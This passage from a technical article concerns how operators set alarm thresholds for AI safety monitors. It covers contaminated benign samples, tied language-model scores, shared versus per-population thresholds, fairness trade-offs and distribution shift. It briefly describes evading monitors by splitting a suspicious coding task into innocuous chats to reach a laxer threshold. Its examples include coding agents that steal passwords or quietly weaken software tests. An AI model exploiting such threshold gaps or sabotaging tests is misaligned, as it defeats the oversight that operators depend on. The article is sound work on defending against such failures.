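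These ranges account for chance in which examples ended up in the test, but not for the possibility that test examples are easier to catch than real cases. If real harmful cases scored half a point lower on average than the test examples, the example monitor's sensitivity at a threshold of 3.09 would be 63%, below the whole 67% to 89% range. Collecting more examples of the same kind would only narrow the range around the wrong number. Chen and colleagues argue that labeled examples rarely cover all the harmful behavior that occurs in deployment, so they build detectors from safe data alone. Their method therefore guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed cases.

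### Harmful cases in the benign sample

Engineers often treat ordinary traffic as benign because almost all of it is, but when alarms are rare, the few harmful runs can push the threshold too high. Suppose a sample of 10,000 coding-agent runs contains about 10 harmful ones, 8 of which score above 3.09, the threshold that gives a 0.1% false positive rate. If the engineer treats every run as benign and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of the sample scores above it, the threshold will be about 3.43. The true false positive rate is then only 0.03%, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 69%. If one run in 100 were harmful, the same method would reduce sensitivity to 10%.

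Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, show how large this effect can be when mislabeling is common. In their example, the two groups' scores are two standard deviations apart, and 15% of the cases in the group whose error rate is capped really belong to the other group. A threshold meant to give a 5% error rate in the capped group gives about 0.6%, and the error rate in the other group rises from 36% to 70%. They correct the threshold using an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The estimate has to err on the low side, because even one that is right on average would let the capped rate exceed its limit too often.

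Reading the highest-scoring cases is a more direct remedy. The 50 highest-scoring of the 10,000 runs would include about nine of the ten harmful ones, and the engineer could remove those nine. Deleting all 50 without reading them would also remove about 41 benign runs, and the resulting threshold would have a false positive rate of about 0.5%, five times the limit. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) also found in real data that unnoticed outliers made detection too cautious and that deleting suspicious cases unread could push false alarms over the limit. Labeling a small number of top-scoring cases and removing only the confirmed outliers recovered much of the lost sensitivity.

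### Tied scores

A language model that rates suspicion from 0 to 1 may use only a few round numbers. If 3% of benign cases score exactly 0.9 and none score higher, a threshold of 0.9 gives a false positive rate of 3% when a score of 0.9 triggers an alarm and zero when only higher scores do, so no threshold gives 1%. Gao requires the score to be strictly above the threshold, so that ties can only reduce the number of false alarms.

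Bista and colleagues measured the effect on three phishing and spam classifiers with a target false positive rate of 1%. One was BERT, a small language model they had trained for the task, and the other two were larger models that they simply asked for a probability. Each pair of figures gives the false positive rate, then the sensitivity.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Threshold tuned on a validation set | Conformal threshold |
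|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

With so few distinct scores, the available thresholds are far apart. The conformal method stayed within the limit but reduced GPT-4o's sensitivity by more than a third. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because tied cases remain tied.

Averaging several runs helps. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary randomly, one run produced 33 distinct scores and a conformal threshold with 28.5% sensitivity. Averaging three runs tripled the computation but produced 105 distinct scores and 73.2% sensitivity. The false positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random takes no extra computation and raised GPT-4o's sensitivity to 80%, but about 17% of decisions then depended on a random number, which would be hard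 to defend to someone whose email the filter had blocked.

### Thresholds that nobody set

A monitor that returns only a yes or no gives engineers no scores to sort, and its threshold is built into the language model without any engineer having chosen it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured such thresholds in eight models.

Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. It then either acted on its prediction or escalated to a human. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, for example 91%. The researchers varied this figure to estimate each model's built-in threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. If a mistake is R times as bad as an escalation, the best threshold is 1 − 1/R, so each built-in threshold implies a value of R,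 which the last column gives.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of a mistake, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite ratio |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stays above half even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. For example, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same company, but their thresholds differ by 38 points. The models misjudged their own accuracy, most often by overestimating it. An overconfident model escalates less than its threshold alone would suggest.

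DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models for a case in which a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

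Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost of acting. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on a film-recommendation task outside its training data. When they removed the stated accuracy, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy figure it had made up.

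These models were judging their own predictions, not looking for harm in someone else's conversation, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to monitors. But a verdict monitor also has to combine a probability with how serious each kind of error is, and in real traffic it isn't given the probability. Stating the seriousness of each error in its prompt is therefore unlikely to be enough. An operator could instead ask for a score, or run the monitor several times on each case and count the yes answers, and then set the threshold on benign cases as before. If only a single verdict is practical, the operator can still measure the monitor's false positive and false negative rates, and should measure them again before using the same prompt with a different model.

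## Using one threshold for several populations

Suppose a company runs the example monitor on both consumer chat and its own coding agents. A single threshold can be the best choice for both if the score estimates the probability that a case is harmful, because that probability already reflects how common harm is in each population. If the score measures only the evidence in the case itself, the threshold has to change with the base rate.

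### Probabilities and evidence

A probability score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of harm, so that 20% of the cases with a score of 0.2 are harmful. It is calibrated within each population if this is true of consumer chats alone and of coding-agent runs alone. The cost rule then says to raise an alarm when

probability of harm > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

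If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the cutoff is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. The cutoff doesn't depend on the base rate because the probability already includes it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that this cutoff minimizes the harm from errors in every group, whatever the group's distribution of scores, as long as a miss is equally bad in every group and so is a false alarm.

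An evidence score is the likelihood ratio, or anything that rises with it. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

log odds of harm = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The likelihood-ratio term is called the weight of evidence in, for example, *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025). An engineer can work out how to turn raw scores into likelihood ratios without knowing the base rate, which is needed only at the last step. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) lists this as one advantage of keeping the likelihood ratio separate from the base rate.

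The example monitor gives an evidence score. A score of s has a log likelihood ratio of 3.93 × s − 7.72 in any population where the two bell curves apply. Putting this into the cost rule gives the best threshold:

t = [7.72 + log(benign cases per harmful case) − log(cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)] / 3.93

With natural logarithms and a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, this gives the same thresholds as before, 2.55 for the coding agents and 3.72 for consumer chat. The two calculations differ only in the middle term, which is 6.91 for the coding agents and 11.51 for consumer chat.

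The monitor can't supply the base rate itself. *Out of a hundred trials* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) explains why, using software that checks whether two recordings have the same speaker. The software can provide a likelihood ratio, but its user has to provide the prior, because the prior depends entirely on the application and isn't in the recordings or the training data. Much the same is true of an AI monitor. A language model may be a partial exception, since it can often infer from a transcript which product the transcript came from, and its score may then include its own estimate of the base rate.

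### Converting a probability to another base rate

An engineer can convert a probability calibrated in one population for use in another:

new odds = old odds × (prior odds in the new population / prior odds in the old one)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives an equivalent formula, which assumes that harmful cases look the same in both populations and that benign cases do too. On a test set where half the cases are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so a probability of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Among the coding agents, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999.

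| Probability calibrated on the test set | The same evidence among coding agents | The same evidence in consumer chat |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 99% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 91% | 9% |

If the engineer applied the 1% cutoff to test-set probabilities without the conversion, the example's threshold would be 0.79, and 21% of benign cases would raise an alarm.

The table also shows how accurate the original probability has to be. In consumer chat, a chat given a 99% probability on the test set would be ignored, while one given 99.9% would be flagged. Current monitors are much less precise than that. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the expected calibration error of several guard models, which is the average gap between a model's stated probability and the actual frequency. The best model's error was almost 9 percentage points. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard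 were among the strongest at classifying, but their stated confidence was less reliable. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a monitor to give calibrated probabilities and reduces this error by 72% on average compared with the best alternative. Even so, for rare harms it is probably safer to treat a monitor's output as a raw score, estimate likelihood ratios from labeled cases, and add the base rate separately.

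Retraining the monitor with a different proportion of harmful examples is a less dependable way to adjust for the base rate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing this proportion has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

### What sharing a threshold costs

Suppose 95% of the company's cases are consumer chats and 5% are coding-agent runs. A million cases then include 59.5 harmful ones on average (9.5 chats and 50 agent runs), or about one in 16,800. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the monitor should flag a case only when its likelihood ratio is at least 168, which puts the best shared threshold at 3.27.

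| Per million cases | Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared threshold** | | | | |
| Consumer chat | 3.27 | 2.4 | 513 | 750 |
| Coding agents | 3.27 | 12.7 | 27 | 1,300 |
| Both | | 15.1 | 540 | 2,050 |
| **Separate thresholds** | | | | |
| Consumer chat | 3.72 | 4.0 | 94 | 490 |
| Coding agents | 2.55 | 4.2 | 269 | 690 |
| Both | | 8.2 | 362 | 1,180 |

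Sharing a threshold increases both misses and false alarms, raising the total loss by almost three-quarters. Compared with separate thresholds, chat users get more than five times as many false alarms, and three times as many harmful agent runs go undetected.

A chat that scores exactly 3.27 has about a 1 in 600 chance of being harmful, while an agent run with the same score has a 14% chance. The operator is therefore interrupting chats that are almost certainly harmless and letting through agent runs that are worth checking.

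A probability calibrated on the combined traffic has the same problem. It would reach 1% at a score of 3.27. That is correct on average over all cases with that score, but much too high for chats and much too low for agent runs. To be calibrated within each population, the probability has to account for each case's population.

Sharing a threshold does little harm when the difference in base rates is smaller. If one population's base rate were four times the other's, a threshold midway between their best ones would suit a base rate twice the lower rate and half the higher one. For the example monitor, being off by a factor of two raises the expected loss by less than 10%.

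### Why the error rates can't all match

An operator might hope to choose thresholds so that the monitor performs equally well everywhere, with the same error rates and equally reliable alarms. Bayes' rule rules this out. Write p for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value. Applied to alarms, the odds form of the rule is

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − miss rate) / false positive rate

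Solving for the false positive rate gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

If a monitor has the same predictive value and miss rate in two populations with different base rates, its false positive rates must be proportional to the populations' prior odds. At a threshold of 3.09, the example monitor has a predictive value of 44%, a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 0.1% for coding agents. To have the same predictive value and miss rate in consumer chat, a monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.001%. The example monitor could reach a predictive value of 44% in consumer chat only with a threshold of about 4.49, where it would catch 29% of harmful chats.

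Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants for their risk of being arrested again. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, COMPAS rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. The software's makers replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. The rearrest rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the error rates had to differ when the predictive values were nearly equal.

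*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. Three conditions can all be true only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: the score is calibrated within each group, harmful cases have the same average score in both groups, and benign cases also have the same average score in both groups. The paper is about people and outcomes such as rearrest, but the mathematics is the same.

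The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole population equals the base rate. Let x be the average score of benign cases and y the average score of harmful ones. Then

p = (1 − p) × x + p × y

which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both populations but p differs, the equation can hold in both only when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that every harmful case scores 1 and every benign case scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can approximately hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

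Equal error rates also conflict with a looser requirement than calibration, that average scores differ between groups by as much as the base rates do. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that both can hold only in trivial cases.

The example monitor's raw score has the same distribution for harmful cases in every population, and the same is true for benign cases, so one threshold gives the same false positive and false negative rates everywhere. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this property holds under any change in the base rates but is incompatible with calibration within each group.

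The theorems leave one narrow option. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) looks for calibrated scores that give equal error rates once a decision-maker applies a cutoff. This is consistent with the theorems because a calibrated score can still have different predictive values in different populations above the same cutoff. The example monitor could provide such a score by reporting only two values in each population, the share of cases above 3.27 that are harmful and the share of cases below it that are. In consumer chat these are 1.4% and nearly zero, and among the coding agents they are 58% and 0.03%. Both populations could then use the 1% cutoff with equal error rates. But the score would hide that some agent runs below 3.27 have a 14% chance of being harmful, and the total cost would still be 2,050.

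### Which rates to equalize

An operator cannot keep everything equal across populations, so they need to choose what to hold constant. One option is the error rates. At the separate thresholds of 3.72 and 2.55, an honest agent run is more than 50 times as likely to raise an alarm as an honest chat. An engineer whose agent gets blocked could fairly object that other people's agents caused the high base rate. Chouldechova analyzes the effect of such a difference when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and mild penalties.

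*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that unequal false positive rates aren't unfair in themselves. In Long's example, a teacher grades two sections of a course, and 80% of the B grades in each section are correct. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in the first section and to 4 of the 10 in the second, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. A student in the second section still has no reason to wish to be in the first, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way.

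Equalizing the error rates also tends to increase the number of errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A, cutoff 0.50 | Group B, cutoff 0.50 | Group B, cutoff 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Miss rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |

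Lowering group B's cutoff makes the error rates nearly equal, but it raises the number of mistakes in group B from about 223 to 268 per 1,000 people. Most of the additional false positives are people with less than a 50% risk, whom the operator would have left alone in group A. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that this conflict is general. In its model of pretrial detention, a single risk cutoff for everyone gives the best balance between crimes prevented and people detained, but equal false positive rates require a different cutoff for each race.

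Long's argument is weaker for a monitor with separate thresholds on an evidence score. The student's paper would get the same grade in either section, but a transcript that scores 3.0 raises an alarm among the coding agents and not in consumer chat, so the person behind it has a reason to prefer consumer chat. The operator is using group membership as evidence, and Long treats which evidence is permissible as a separate question. Using someone's choice of product as evidence seems fairly harmless. Setting a lower threshold for everyone who writes in a certain language would be much harder to defend, even if the base rate among them were higher.

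Long also accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If each false alarm does more damage in a community that already has many of them, a higher threshold is justified in communities with high false positive rates.

A second option is to set thresholds so that alarms have the same predictive value in every population. Reviewers who handle a single queue could then treat every alarm alike. But as the calculation for consumer chat showed, this can lose most of the sensitivity in the population where harm is rarest. It also conflicts with the cost rule, which makes the weakest alarms in each population equally likely to be correct but lets the overall predictive values differ, at 5.6% in consumer chat and 15% among the coding agents. If reviewers need to know how seriously to take an alarm, the operator can show them the probability of harm for that case.

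A common cost rule treats cases with the same probability of harm alike and minimizes the total cost. Its main weakness is that it assumes an error is equally bad in every population. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) lists differences in how bad errors are among the reasons to depart from a single probability cutoff, along with decision-makers who dislike uncertainty and decisions that affect one another. A false alarm in consumer chat, for example, might cut off a person asking about an overdose. If false alarms there were ten times as bad as those among the agents, the best chat threshold would rise from 3.72 to 4.31.

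The common cost rule seems the best starting point when the populations are products or types of work, with costs adjusted where they clearly differ. The case for equal error rates is stronger when the populations are groups of people who can't easily leave and a false alarm carries a real penalty.

A shared threshold also doesn't guarantee equal false positive rates. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds at which several monitors flagged 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats.

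### One threshold or several

A shared threshold is simpler to explain and maintain, and it needs less data. Guaranteeing a false positive rate below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 benign cases for one threshold. Setting three thresholds independently would take three such samples, which a new product may not have.

Whether separate thresholds justify the extra data they need depends on how different the populations are. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) studies software that reads fields from documents and accepts a result without human review if its confidence is high enough. It compares a shared threshold with a separate one for each group. With unlimited data, separate thresholds let the software accept at least as many results at the same error limit. Their advantage is clearest when some groups have few errors and the confidence score barely predicts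 errors within a group, because a shared threshold then has to be stricter for the reliable groups to offset errors in the others. With limited data, sampling error can outweigh this advantage for small groups.

An operator with an evidence score can often avoid this tradeoff. If the score distribution for harmful cases is the same in every population, and likewise for benign cases, the operator can learn the likelihood ratios from one large sample and then estimate only the base rate for each new population. That estimate can be rough, because an error of a factor of two adds little to the expected loss.

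Separate thresholds also give attackers a reason to move to the population with the higher threshold, for example by splitting a suspicious coding task into ordinary-looking chats. With a shared threshold, moving makes no difference. In the example, separate thresholds reduce the total loss by about 870 units per million cases. Each harmful case that moves from the coding agents to consumer chat becomes 33 percentage points more likely to escape detection, which adds 33 units of loss on average. If 27 of the 50 harmful cases moved, this would cancel the reduction.

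This matters only when the source of the harm can choose which population it appears in. An attacker with a stolen account can, but a company's own coding agent that ignores its instructions usually can't move its activity into consumer chat.

OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards show why it is appealing to treat populations differently and why membership in them must be controlled. Security researchers look for weaknesses in software, as attackers do, so a monitor can easily mistake one for the other. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes monitoring for suspicious activity and a program that gives verified defenders easier access. Under the rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, monitors sent high-risk requests to a less capable model, and affected users could regain access by joining the program, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Joining has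 much the same effect as raising the alarm threshold for those users.

OpenAI checks identities to limit switching into populations with more lenient thresholds, and its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits reselling access or passing it on to third parties. In 2025, Anthropic listed the abuse of exemptions for trusted users among the ways someone might get sustained help with weapons of mass destruction, though it considered this unlikely given its safeguards. If an operator can't verify who belongs to a population, giving it a lenient threshold is risky even if the current base rate justifies one.

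### Choosing for the worst plausible base rate

A new population may have no reliable base rate. The most cautious response is to choose the threshold whose highest possible cost, over all base rates, is as low as possible. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) describes this as a minimax test, also called an equalizer rule because it makes the two kinds of error equally costly:

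miss rate × cost of a miss = false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

The expected loss is then the same at every base rate. Brümmer and colleagues show that it is also the highest expected loss a well-calibrated system can have if its user knows the base rate and sets the threshold accordingly.

For the example monitor, the two sides are equal at a threshold of 0.99, where the false positive rate is 16%, or about 160,000 false alarms per million chats. The rule protects against a base rate of about 32%, where the decision is hardest, but nobody expects that large a share of consumer chats to be harmful.

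Limiting the calculation to plausible base rates gives a more sensible answer. Suppose the operator thinks the base rate in consumer chat is about 1 in 100,000 but could be as high as 1 in 10,000. The worst case is then the highest rate, 1 in 10,000, for which the best threshold is 3.14.

| Cost per million chats | Threshold 3.72 | Threshold 3.14 |
|---|---|---|
| If 1 in 100,000 is harmful | 520 | 1,070 |
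| If 1 in 10,000 is harmful | 4,280 | 2,990 |

The lower threshold costs about 1,290 units less than the higher one if the high base rate is correct, but about 550 more if the expected base rate is correct. In the second case, it is also slightly worse than having no monitor, which would cost 1,000. The lower threshold is the better of the two only if the operator thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the high base rate is correct.

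An operator willing to assign rough probabilities to the base rates can do better than either. For any fixed threshold, the expected cost is linear in the base rate, so the best threshold is the one for the average base rate. If the base rate has a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000 and a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 53,000 and the best threshold is 3.56. The worst-case choice makes more sense where an attacker can raise the base rate at will, because past frequencies are then unreliable for predicting future ones.

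One compromise, used in medicine, is to set a few thresholds that each cover a range of base rates. Doctors who suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, often measure D-dimer, a substance that forms when clots break down. A low level makes an embolism unlikely enough to skip a scan. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* uses Bayes' rule to explain why the threshold depends on how likely an embolism was before the test.

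*Derivation and Validation of a 4-Level Clinical Pretest Probability Score* aims to keep the remaining risk of embolism below 2%. A D-dimer level below 1.0 µg/mL has a likelihood ratio of 0.08, which meets this target if no more than 20% of the patients have an embolism. A level below a stricter, age-dependent cutoff has a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which meets the target at a prevalence of up to 65%. The researchers therefore assigned the first cutoff to low-risk patients and the second to moderate-risk patients. High-risk patients get a scan whatever their D-dimer level, and very-low-risk patients need neither test.

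A similar method, PEGeD, reduced the share of patients who had a scan by 17.6 percentage points in a Canadian study, according to *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*. Other researchers applied PEGeD to 3,302 patients and found that it would have ruled out an embolism in 1,621 of them. Of those, 38 (2.3%) had one at the time or within three months. Thirty-six of the 38 were among the 414 patients whose D-dimer was low enough for the lenient cutoff but too high for the age-adjusted one, so the risk in that group was almost 9%.

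## What must stay the same for a threshold to transfer

Doctors who use the D-dimer rules assume that the test's likelihood ratios are the same for their patients as for those in the original study. The example monitor has so far relied on a similar assumption, that its two bell curves are the same in every population. A threshold transfers if its sensitivity and false positive rate in a new population are the same as where engineers validated it. Whether they are depends on how the new population differs.

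| | Only the base rate differs | The kinds of cases differ | Only the definition of harm differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Same | Usually different | Unknown until someone relabels the cases |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Same | Usually different | Unknown until someone relabels the cases |
| Positive predictive value | Different | Usually different | Unknown until someone relabels the cases |
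| Threshold with the lowest cost | Different | Usually different | Usually different |
| Alarm rate | Different | Usually different | Same |

### When only the base rate changes

In a base-rate shift, harmful cases become more or less common, but scores within the harmful group and within the benign group keep the same distribution. Sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore stay the same. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that this holds at every threshold and that the AUROC also stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call a base-rate shift label shift or prior probability shift, while that paper counts a change in how common a disease is as a change in "case-mix".

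Guarantees for a single group, such as a cap on the false positive rate, also transfer. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that calibration scores from one group remain valid for new cases from that group. A guarantee about all cases together, such as the overall share of correct decisions, may not transfer.

But a threshold can keep its error rates and still be the wrong choice. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the coding agents' best threshold is 2.55 when 1 in 1,000 runs is harmful. If a wave of attacks raises that rate to 1 in 100, 2.55 is no longer the best threshold.

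| Threshold | Missed per million runs | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 (old) | 840 | 5,300 | 89,000 | 63% |
| 1.96 (best for the new base rate) | 250 | 24,600 | 49,000 | 28% |

The old threshold's expected loss is now 80% higher than the best threshold's, even though both error rates are exactly as validated and the share of alarms that are correct has risen from 15% to 63%. For the same reason, Bentley and colleagues recommend that testing policies address each setting separately, even when a test's accuracy is known. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) adapts the threshold to an estimate of the new prevalence.

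### When the kinds of cases change

In a case-mix shift, the harmful or benign cases are of different kinds than before, so their scores have a different distribution. For example, coding agents might start doing more security work, which looks more suspicious to the monitor. If this raises benign scores by half a standard deviation, the centre of the benign curve moves from 0 to 0.5. The threshold of 3.09 is then only 2.59 above the centre, and

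false positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.59) ≈ 0.5%

That is almost five times the validated rate. The next table compares this shift with two others of the same size, with the threshold still at 3.09 and one run in 1,000 harmful.

| Change in scores | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.1% | 0.997 | 44% |
| Benign scores rise by 0.5 | 80% | 0.5% | 0.992 | 14% |
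| Harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.992 | 39% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 91% | 0.5% | 0.997 | 16% |

If all scores rise by the same amount, raising the threshold to 3.59 restores both original error rates. If only benign scores rise, the same correction restores the false positive rate but lowers sensitivity to 63%, because the two groups now overlap more. AUROC can't be used to check a threshold here, because it doesn't change when all scores rise equally, even though false alarms at the original threshold increase almost fivefold.

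The alarm rate alone can't show whether scores have shifted within each group or harmful runs have become more common. If benign scores rise by 0.5, alarms on the coding agents' runs increase from about 1,800 to 5,600 per million. They would increase by the same amount if scores within each group stayed the same but harmful runs became almost six times as common. Reviewers could tell the difference by reading some of the alarms, since 14% would be correct in the first case and 82% in the second.

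### When probabilities transfer and error rates don't

Some shifts in case mix don't change the probability of harm for cases with the same known facts. Van Amsterdam explains that this depends on whether a prediction infers causes from effects or effects from causes. A test for a current heart attack infers the cause from its effects, such as chest pain and an abnormal heart trace. A cardiac center sees more heart attacks than a family doctor, but if the attacks produce the same signs in both places, sensitivity and specificity transfer. Predicting a future heart attack from age and cholesterol infers an effect from its causes. If the center's patients are older but have the same risk at a given age and cholesterol level, the predicted probabilities transfer but the error rates don't.

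A monitor that reads a finished transcript for traces of sabotage resembles the first kind of test. One that uses an agent's task and permissions to estimate how likely a run is to go wrong resembles the second. A cutoff at a 1% probability could transfer for this second monitor even if its error rates changed. Many monitors probably use both kinds of information, so neither property will hold exactly for them.

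van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 validation studies of 342 prediction models for heart disease. The relative change in AUROC between the original study and later ones had a variance about eight times as large for models that predict the future as for diagnostic models. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the studies were of diagnostic models.

A wrong assumption about what transfers can distort the meaning of a positive result. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) gives an example loosely based on a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the first population, 11% of people develop the disease, including 30% of carriers. In the second, 18% develop it, including 40% of carriers. Someone who knew only the second population's overall rate would estimate the carriers' risk at 30% if they assumed that predictive values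 transfer, or 43% if they assumed that sensitivity and specificity do. Neither estimate is right, because the variant and the other causes of the disease are all more common in the second population. A third method, which spreads the increase across all the causes, gives 38%.

### When the definition of harm changes

Suppose the operator of the coding agents decides that using a password without permission is harmful even if it does no damage. This moves 1,000 runs per million, 280 of which raised alarms, from the benign group to the harmful group.

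| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs per million | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Alarms | 1,799 | 1,799 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Positive predictive value | 44% | 60% |

An engineer can't calculate the second column from the first, because the old labels don't show which benign runs involved such a password. Someone has to reread the old test cases, including those that raised no alarm. A new definition can also change how well a model separates the two groups, as happened with the three definitions of sepsis in the study by Dutta and colleagues.

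### Why base rates and case mix change together

A pure base-rate shift would require every kind of harmful case to become more or less common by the same factor. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a more realistic change, in which a disease becomes more common in some age groups than in others while its symptoms at each age stay the same. Something similar could happen with coding agents. Suppose 1,000 of every million runs are harmful. Of these, 800 steal passwords, and the monitor catches 90% of them. The other 200 quietly weaken software tests, and the monitor catches 40% of them, so overall sensitivity is 80%. If the number of runs that weaken tests triples, the base rate rises to 1,400 per million and overall sensitivity falls to 69%, even though the monitor still catches the same share of each kind.

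A test's performance can vary between groups of patients, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces much of it to borderline cases. Doctors diagnose diabetes when blood sugar exceeds a fixed level, but every measurement has some error, so people near that level are the easiest to misclassify. In a population with lower blood sugar overall, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do are mostly just above the level, so the test misses a larger share of them. It also wrongly flags a smaller share of healthy people, who are mostly further below the level. A monitor could behave the same way if harmfulness is a matter of degree and misuse is mostly borderline in an ordinary product but more blatant in one that attracts attackers.

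Severity matters for a similar reason. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test that researchers try out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either clearly pregnant or a companion who clearly isn't, so the test looks better than it would among women in the first days of pregnancy. In another hypothetical example, a family doctor finds two studies of a test for bacterial infection. One compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopedic clinic and reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other tests people from the general population and reports 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If the doctor correctly assumes that a tenth of their patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first study and 50% based on the second.

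Referral changes both the base rate and the case mix by design. *Test accuracy of faecal calprotectin for inflammatory bowel disease* examined 5,970 results of a stool test that British family doctors use. The doctors referred about half of the patients to specialists. Specificity was lower among referred patients because most of the patients the doctors didn't refer were healthy and had negative results.

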